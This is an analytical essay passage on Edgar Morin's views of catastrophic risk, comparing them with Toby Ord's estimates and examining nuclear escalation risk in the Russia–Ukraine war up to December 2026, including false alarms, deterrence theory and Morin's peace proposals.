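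He objected to seeking immortality. The sun will die, accidents will still happen, and people who expected to live forever might fear them more than mortals do. A society whose members lived for 500 years would have little room for children, and he thought new ideas come with new generations. He also feared that a totalitarian power in control of genetics and medicine could produce people who were content to be slaves. This would be a deeper loss of freedom than surveillance causes, since the victims would not want to escape.

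### Artificial and living machines

Morin's neglect of AI as a threat to survival may partly reflect his idea of what a machine is. Dicks (2019) argues that Morin broke with the "paradigm of the artificial machine" of American cybernetics, the study of control and self-regulation in machines and animals, in the first volume of *La Méthode* (1977). Morin still regarded living things as machines, but he extended the term to stars and whirlpools and asked how each kind of machine organises itself.

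In "Terre-Patrie", Morin and Kern contrast artificial machines with living ones. An artificial machine consists of very reliable parts, but the whole is less reliable than any of them, because one local fault can stop it. If a device has 500 essential parts that fail independently, and each has a 99.9 per cent chance of lasting the year, the device has only about a 61 per cent chance. When it breaks down, someone outside has to repair it. A living machine consists of unreliable parts, such as proteins that soon degrade, but it replaces them and repairs itself, so the whole outlasts its parts.

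An artificial machine carries out a programme, a fixed sequence that works as long as nothing unexpected happens, while a living machine can devise a strategy, inventing its behaviour amid uncertainty and chance. Morin and Kern feared that offices, factories and schools were imposing the logic of the artificial machine on people, making them fast, predictable and specialised but weakening their judgement.

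Poker is a good test of this contrast because players cannot see one another's cards or know which will come next. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's computer player, Pluribus, beat elite professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It had learned the game, including how to bluff, by playing against copies of itself, and it searched for a better plan as a hand developed. That is strategy in Morin and Kern's sense, at least within the rules of a game, so their claim that artificial machines are capable only of a programme no longer holds.

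Morin might have answered that Pluribus is still a programme. This reply is weak, because he thought a cell was capable of strategy even though it obeys the laws of chemistry. He could also have pointed out that a living machine is a subject that must maintain its own existence, whereas Pluribus had no need to keep itself alive and played a game its designers had chosen. That difference is real, but it concerns whose purposes a strategy serves, and the machine can still be the better strategist.

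His best reply would start from a concession in "Terre-Patrie", which noted that computers had only recently begun to apply a general intelligence to varied problems and that a "complex logic" was just entering them. Morin and Kern hoped that such machines would take over narrow work and let people recover general skills. Morin could therefore accept the result and treat it as further evidence about techno-science, the process he thought nobody controlled. Machines that can devise strategies could help to produce the next technique, and fewer people would need to understand each step. This reply would preserve his account of techno-science but give up the old contrast between machines. It would also have given him a good reason to reconsider whether AI belonged on the list with the bomb.

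### Ord's probabilities

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord did put AI on that list, near the top. In *The Precipice* (2020), he also dates the start of the era of risk to 1945, but to the first atomic test, in New Mexico on 16 July, three weeks before Hiroshima. He estimates the chance that each danger will cause an "existential catastrophe" in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next century | Place in Morin's writings |
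|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Means of self-annihilation |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Part of the ecological threat to survival |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Biological weapons, named in passing |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Computers as a threat to freedom |

Morin and Ord were measuring slightly different things. Ord's term covers anything that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, including a collapse without recovery or a tyranny without end. Morin's society of submission would count if it lasted for ever, but he did not believe that it could. He told Jordaa and Moyoin that even the worst computerised system would have flaws, as in the film *The Matrix*, and that somebody would always emerge to save the world. He also took hope from Mikhail Gorbachev, who ended Soviet totalitarianism from its highest office. But that example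 shows how much a dictatorship depends on the people who run it, who may change their minds or be succeeded by others. A state that could automate its police and informers would depend on fewer people, so past dictatorships are a poor guide to how long it could last.

Morin accepted the idea of probability. In the *Le Monde* article of 2002–2003 he criticised the philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy for proposing that people regard catastrophe as inevitable in order to avoid it. He argued that this could make them passive, and that Dupuy had confused the inevitable with the probable. He defined the probable as the course of events that an observer at a given time and place expects on the best available information. In late 1941 such an observer would have expected Hitler to dominate Europe for a long time, but within months an Allied victory had become the likely outcome. Ord uses probability in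 much the same way, as a degree of belief that depends on evidence, but he attaches a figure to it.

Morin gave no figures, and so avoided a precision that nobody can justify. Humanity has never gone extinct, so no rate can be calculated from past cases, and Ord himself warns that his estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of three. A list of separate probabilities can also hide the links between dangers, which were Morin's main concern. An arms race in AI, for example, might make nuclear war more likely. Ord allows for this by discussing "risk factors" such as war between great powers, but readers tend to remember the single figures.

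Without estimates like Ord's, Morin had no way to set priorities. On Ord's figures, halving the risk from AI would do fifty times as much good as eliminating the risk from nuclear war. Even if Ord overestimated the AI risk threefold and underestimated the nuclear risk threefold, AI would still be about eleven times as dangerous. A critic who thinks nuclear war is the greater threat can therefore work out how wrong Ord would have to be, but Morin's warnings can't be tested in this way. He wrote around 2003 that all current processes were leading to catastrophe, and in 2024 that catastrophes were probable. He gave no date, scale or likelihood, so readers can't tell whether he thought the danger had grown in the meantime, or what would have persuaded him that it had shrunk.

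## Ukraine and the risk of nuclear escalation, 2022 to 2026

Morin was more definite about the war in Ukraine than about catastrophe in general. In June 2022 he judged it "currently probable" that the fighting would spread across Europe and lead to missile strikes on Russia and the United States. He gave his reasons in two essays, the first written two weeks after Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and returned to them in a short book in 2023.

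### An aggressor and a spiral

In *On the Edge of the Abyss*, the essay of 9 March in which he recalled the Cuban crisis, Morin wrote that the war was simple in that a great power had attacked a peaceful nation, but that its origins were complex. Vladimir Putin wanted to regain control of the Slavic part of the old Russian Empire, while NATO was taking in one former Soviet ally after another. Russia's wars in Chechnya and Georgia alarmed the West, and NATO's growth reminded the Kremlin of earlier attempts to encircle it. Each side's precautions provoked the other, which is positive feedback in the sense of *Terre-Patrie*. Morin could also say that he had foreseen the conflict. In *Le Monde* in May 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, he had called for a federal Ukraine that would link East and West.

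Some of Morin's evidence for NATO's part in the escalation is wrong. He wrote that the American president had promised Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 that the alliance would not expand. The best-known assurance came from the secretary of state, James Baker, in February 1990, during talks on German unification, and no treaty contained it. Morin also counted American bases in Central Asia as part of the encirclement, but the last of them had closed in 2014. When Finland joined NATO in April 2023, it more than doubled the alliance's land border with Russia, and Moscow protested but did not attack. If Moscow held back because Ukraine matters far more to Putin than Finland does, that shifts the blame from NATO towards Putin's designs on Ukraine.

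Morin concluded that the West could "afford neither weakness nor strength", because weakness would abandon Ukraine and open intervention could start a world war. He asked where the border lay between sanctions, arms deliveries, foreign volunteers and war itself, and did not claim to know. By August he no longer felt himself to be a pacifist, he told Della Seta (2022) in an interview for the *Corriere della Sera*. He said Europe was right to help Ukraine with money and even weapons, but should also try to mediate and not leave that to Turkey.

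### An indirect war

By early June the West was sending Ukraine more and heavier weapons. Morin (2022), in *Escalation and Collapse*, described how humanitarian aid had led to defensive weapons and then to weapons for counter-attack. "We are participating in the real war without having entered it", he wrote. He called this an indirect war, with sanctions as its economic front.

Morin saw the danger in a cycle of escalation. More weapons allow Ukraine to resist longer and hit harder, Russia retaliates more widely, and that retaliation becomes a reason to send more weapons. Meanwhile, each side increasingly treats the other as a criminal. At any point, bombs falling on Russian or European soil, by accident or not, could turn the indirect war into a direct one.

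French politicians have since argued over a narrower, legal version of this point. In September 2026 the left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon opposed sending long-range weapons because they might make France a belligerent. The political scientist Philippe Marlière, whom Oberdoff (2026) interviewed for *L'Opinion*, dismissed this as another excuse made for Russia in the name of de-escalation. Most lawyers hold that supplying arms does not by itself make a state a party to a war. This does not refute Morin's argument, which depends on how Moscow reacts, whatever the law permits.

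### Deterrence, accident and madness

Morin thought that Washington and its allies discounted Putin's threats because they trusted nuclear deterrence. They assumed Russia would not try to annihilate them because they would annihilate Russia in return. He found two gaps in this reasoning. Somebody might launch a weapon unintentionally and provoke an immediate reply, or the decision might fall to a dictator "in a rage or delirium". Deterrence works by influencing a decision, so it cannot prevent an unintended launch or restrain a ruler who has stopped caring about the consequences. The German philosopher Karl Jaspers had made a similar argument in 1958. As Bousquet recounts, Jaspers accepted that terror might postpone nuclear war, but thought that miscalculation or desperation would eventually cause it unless people abolished war first.

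*Producing Collapse* (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022) lists four ways a nuclear war could begin: a deliberate strike, an accident, an unauthorised launch, and a launch in response to a false alarm. Morin named the first two but left out false alarms, which provide much of the best evidence for his case.

On 9 November 1979 screens in American command centres showed a massive Soviet attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite signalled that five missiles were rising from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the alert. In January 1995 Russian radar crews picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before they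 established that it was no threat.

Pelopidas, who studies the role of luck in nuclear crises, thinks that calling these episodes successes because people checked the warnings and nobody fired gives too much credit to control. An escape is lucky if it depended on something nobody had arranged, such as which officer was on duty. Petrov believed that his colleagues, who had trained purely as soldiers, might have passed the alarm up the chain of command.

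There have probably also been more cases than the known ones. Mian and Pelopidas argue that nuclear institutions have to appear in perfect control, or their threats lose credibility and their own public becomes frightened. They cite the memoirs of Admiral Jean Philippon, President de Gaulle's chief of staff. Philippon never told de Gaulle that a French Mirage IV bomber had once taken off with a nuclear weapon under its wing because of a technical failure.

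No state has ever reported an accidental nuclear explosion, a remarkable record for such a dangerous technology, but even a tiny failure rate would be too high. Mian and Pelopidas quote the journalist Eric Schlosser's calculation that if a single American weapon had been stolen or had exploded, the control system would still have been 99.99857 per cent successful. The absence of nuclear war since Nagasaki is also weak evidence that the risk has been low. If the risk had been one per cent every year, the chance of getting through the following eighty-one years without a nuclear war would have been about 44 per cent.

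Defenders of deterrence have thought about accidents more than Morin acknowledged. In 1960 the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that although a government cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, it can credibly threaten to let a crisis become so tense that everyone might lose control of it. Fear of an accident therefore helps keep leaders careful. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz added that deterrence does not require wise or calm leaders, only leaders unwilling to risk their country for a limited gain. Leaders also have time to check a warning before they retaliate, because an enemy cannot destroy missiles on submarines in a first strike.

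The war in Ukraine fits this defence quite well. NATO has sent weapons but kept its armies out, and Russia has not bombed the Polish depots and railways that the weapons pass through. So deterrence can restrain frightened and fallible people, which is hard to explain on Morin's account. The risk may still be serious, since on Schelling's theory the danger has to be real to frighten anyone. Deterrence also protected the invasion, because Russia's nuclear arsenal is a large part of why no Western army came to Ukraine's defence.

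The two gaps Morin identified are therefore real, but they do not show that the West should stop relying on deterrence while Russia keeps its weapons. They better support safeguards, such as taking missiles off high alert or requiring more than one person to approve a launch. Morin did not propose any such safeguards, just as he had not in "Terre-Patrie".

### *De guerre en guerre*

The invasion also reminded Morin of the wars he had lived through. In *De guerre en guerre*, Morin (2023) discusses them from 1940 onwards: the Second World War, Algeria, Yugoslavia, Iraq and Ukraine. He explained that he wrote the book so that the lessons of these wars might help people "éviter la pire tragédie d'une nouvelle guerre mondiale" (avoid the worst tragedy of a new world war).

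Morin's book opens with Pforzheim, a small German city. In February 1945, when Germany was already beaten, 367 British bombers destroyed it and killed 17,000 civilians. De Monticelli (2023), an Italian philosopher who reviewed the book, dwells on Morin's reaction. He felt horror at the ruins but quickly suppressed it by telling himself that this was war. Morin writes that he became fully conscious of the barbarity of bombing cities in the name of civilisation only after Russia invaded Ukraine.

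Morin did not regret fighting the Nazis, but he uses himself as an example of how people on the right side also deceive themselves. According to Cristiano (2023), another Italian reviewer, Morin organised an exhibition on Nazi crimes in 1944 with a Soviet embassy file that blamed the Germans for the massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn. Polish friends told him in 1956 that this was untrue, and decades later Gorbachev admitted that Stalin had ordered the massacre. De Monticelli overlooks Morin's confession of error when concluding that time has proved all his positions right.

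The book contains another mistake of the kind it warns against. Both reviewers report that it puts the death toll from the bombing of Dresden at more than 300,000. A commission of historians appointed by the city concluded in 2010 that the raids had killed at most 25,000 people. Figures in the hundreds of thousands began with Nazi propaganda.

Morin connects these memories to escalation through what he calls radicalisation. In wartime, people come to regard the whole enemy nation as criminal, not only its army or rulers. They see spies everywhere, ban the enemy's musicians and athletes, and treat anyone who proposes talks as a traitor. This war hysteria makes compromise harder, so the fighting continues and produces new crimes, which seem to justify the hatred. Morin had watched this happen in Algeria and Yugoslavia. Ceruti (2023), who wrote the preface to the Italian edition, explains that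 the process has been more dangerous since Hiroshima because an escalation that once ended in ruined cities could now end in self-annihilation. Morin (2023) drew the same connection in *La Repubblica* that February. He ends the book by warning that a new world war would be worse than the one before.

Morin's account of radicalisation explains convincingly how wars become crueller, but less convincingly how they become larger. The wars in Algeria and Yugoslavia, his best examples, were terribly violent but stayed regional. The few people who control nuclear weapons do not have to share the public's hatred. In 1962 Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a compromise although their countries loathed each other's systems. Hatred can limit what leaders dare to concede, but their fears also affect whether a war spreads.

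Vitali (2023) also points to Morin's "ecology of action", the principle that actions escape the intentions of the people who take them. It means that even a purely defensive war can set off reactions that nobody can control. But a ceasefire is an action too, and the principle gives no reason to expect its consequences to be less harmful.

### Was a wider war "currently probable"?

In June 2022, Morin expected the war in Ukraine to last and intensify, which it did. He also judged it "currently probable (knowing also that the improbable can happen)" that one slip after another would spread it to the rest of Europe, with intercontinental missiles striking Russia and the United States. He imagined a third world war of a new type, fought with tactical nuclear weapons, drones and cyberattacks. By December 2026, this wider war had not happened.

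Morin had grounds for alarm. Putin had put his nuclear forces on higher alert three days after the invasion, and in April 2022 he promised "lightning fast" retaliation against anyone who interfered. That October President Biden warned that even one tactical nuclear weapon could lead to "Armageddon", as Bousquet notes. The journalist Bob Woodward later reported that American intelligence had put the chance of Russian nuclear use that autumn at about 50 per cent. But that estimate concerned a strike inside Ukraine, a much smaller event than the one Morin described.

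Arms control also deteriorated. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin announced in June 2023 that the first Russian nuclear warheads had arrived in Belarus, and in November he withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty banning nuclear tests.

Several of the slips that Morin feared took place as well:

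| Date | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | A missile, probably from Ukraine's air defences, kills two people in Poland | NATO concludes that Russia did not attack |
| August 2024 | Ukrainian troops invade Russia's Kursk region | Russia counter-attacks with conventional forces and North Korean troops |
| November 2024 | Ukraine fires American long-range missiles into Russia | Russia loosens its nuclear doctrine and fires a new missile, without a nuclear warhead, at Dnipro |
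| June 2025 | Ukrainian drones destroy strategic bombers at Russian air bases | Russia answers with conventional strikes |
| September 2025 | About twenty Russian drones enter Poland, and NATO aircraft shoot some down | Poland calls for consultations with its allies |

Russia's new doctrine of November 2024 lowered the stated threshold for using nuclear weapons. Russia had previously reserved a nuclear response to conventional attack for cases that threatened the state's existence. Under the new doctrine, a threat to the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus could be enough, as could news of a mass launch of missiles or drones across the border. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Ukraine and NATO had already created situations in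 which Russia considers a nuclear strike.

Medvedev also wrote that Moscow had not yet seen a direct need for one. Analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, regard his threats as part of a coordinated campaign to frighten the West out of helping Ukraine. A Ukrainian report on their analysis, *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари* (2026), adds that Ukraine has been striking targets in Russia for years. This counts against the picture of a ruler in a rage, because a government that repeatedly threatens over its red lines but does not use nuclear weapons when they are crossed seems to be calculating, though it could miscalculate.

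The week before Medvedev's article, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that nuclear war cannot be won and should never be fought. The declaration offers only limited reassurance, because Russia had signed the same words with the other four recognised nuclear powers in January 2022, seven weeks before it invaded Ukraine.

The absence of a wider war by December 2026 does not strictly refute Morin's forecast that one was probable, because he gave no deadline and allowed for the improbable. Allowing for the improbable is no fault in itself, since a probable event may still not happen. The missing deadline is a bigger problem. If "probable" meant an even chance within one year, and the risk stayed constant, the chance of avoiding a wider war for the four and a half years to December 2026 was only about 4 per cent, and the forecast has failed badly. If it meant an even chance within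 five years, the chance of avoiding one was about 54 per cent, and the outcome is no surprise. A rival forecaster who had put the five-year risk at 5 per cent would have given a 95 per cent chance of avoiding a wider war, so the outcome favours the rival over the five-year version of Morin's forecast by less than two to one.

Morin's definition of the probable is a better test because it depends on the best information available at the time. In June 2022 that information included Putin's threats, but also NATO's refusal in March to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine and Biden's promise not to send troops. Both sides were visibly working to avoid a direct clash. It was reasonable to fear a wider war, but the evidence did not make it the more likely outcome. None of the slips over the next four years led to a wider war, which further weakens Morin's reasoning.

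### The settlement and its price

Morin's peace proposal changed during the war. In March 2022 he wanted a neutral, federal Ukraine that would keep the Donbas, the largely Russian-speaking industrial region in the east. By 26 May, writing in *L'Obs*, Morin (2022) no longer thought that possible. He argued that Ukraine's independence was essential but its territorial integrity was not, and that the people of the Donbas should choose in a referendum between a separate republic and union with Russia. Russia and Ukraine would share the region's wealth either way. If Russia kept the coast of the Sea of Azov, Mariupol and Odesa would become free ports, and the West would help pay for reconstruction because its weapons had contributed to the destruction. In June he added a special status for Crimea, and in August he wanted Ukraine to be both neutral and a member of the European Union.

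Parts of Morin's proposals were realistic. Russian and Ukrainian negotiators had discussed neutrality with outside guarantees in Istanbul in spring 2022. Morin also asked for Ukrainian grain to reach the countries that needed it, and in July 2022 the United Nations and Turkey, which he distrusted as a mediator, arranged this while the war continued.

However, neutrality had already failed to protect Ukraine, which was non-aligned by law when Russia seized Crimea in 2014. A fair referendum would also have been hard to hold in a region that Russia partly occupied and that many inhabitants had fled. In September 2022, Moscow staged votes in four occupied regions and used them to justify annexation. Morin treated Crimea as not really Ukrainian, but in the 1991 referendum a majority of voters there supported Ukraine's independence, as did more than 80 per cent in the Donbas.

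A larger objection is that the plan would reward the invasion and invite another. Critics who name Morin have been mild. Cristiano's main complaint is that Morin sometimes takes a one-sided view of other conflicts, such as the fight against Islamist terrorism. Stronger criticism comes from people who reject this kind of peace without mentioning him. *The French Socio-Intellectual Discourse on the Russian–Ukrainian War* (Kyrydon and Troyan, 2025) cites the philosopher Bernard-Henri Lévy, who believes that a peace built on concessions to Putin would only lead to new wars, and that a dictatorship advances until it meets resistance. Jean-Dominique Giuliani, president of the Robert Schuman Foundation, once thought it unwise to provoke Russia, but now believes that admitting Ukraine to NATO in 2008 would have prevented the war.

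The objection is especially awkward for Morin because a settlement meant to reduce the danger of 2022 could speed up the spread of nuclear weapons, which he feared in 1993. Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads in return for assurances about its borders. If Russia gained territory with the help of nuclear threats, other governments could conclude that they need nuclear weapons, either to take land or to keep it.

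Morin answered part of this criticism in *De guerre en guerre*. As Cristiano quotes it, he rejects the comparison with Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938. He argues that only a hopelessly beaten army capitulates, as France's did in 1871 and 1940, whereas the rough balance of forces in Ukraine made a compromise possible. He adds that the West had negotiated with Stalin and Mao. Cristiano infers that Morin wanted Ukraine armed well enough to avoid capitulation, but not in pursuit of victory. This answers the charge of surrender but does not explain what would stop Russia from attacking again. For that he relied on an international guarantee involving NATO, but a guarantee deters only if the guarantors are prepared to fight, which brings back the risk of a wider war.

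Morin complained in 2023 that hardly anyone in Europe spoke up for peace. *Cessez-le-feu immédiat en Ukraine !* (Collin, 2026) reports that by October 2026 a third of French people held Ukraine partly responsible for the war and fewer than half approved of further military aid. Collin thinks they are mistaken. The balance of forces that Morin described has largely held. Jomini of the West (2026) reports in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* that in late November Russia had a net loss of territory for the sixth week in a row, and considers it very likely that Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has run out of strength. The air war is still dangerous. Noonan (2026) writes in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 2, 2026* that the Kremlin has openly accepted the risk that its long-range strikes will endanger foreign embassies.

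Diplomats are again preparing for talks. Fenbert (2026), in *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*, reports that the European Commission announced that Ukrainian, European and American officials were "fully aligned" after they met in early December. The director of the CIA expects Putin to consider diplomacy only if his winter campaign fails, according to Culverwell (2026), in *Putin could turn to diplomacy if Russia's winter offensive fails*. President Zelensky has offered a ceasefire along the present front line, which he calls a "very big compromise" in Culverwell (2026), *Ukraine ready for ceasefire along current front line, Zelensky says*. Such a ceasefire would stop the fighting without settling who owns the occupied land, which Morin's referendum would have decided, possibly in Russia's favour.
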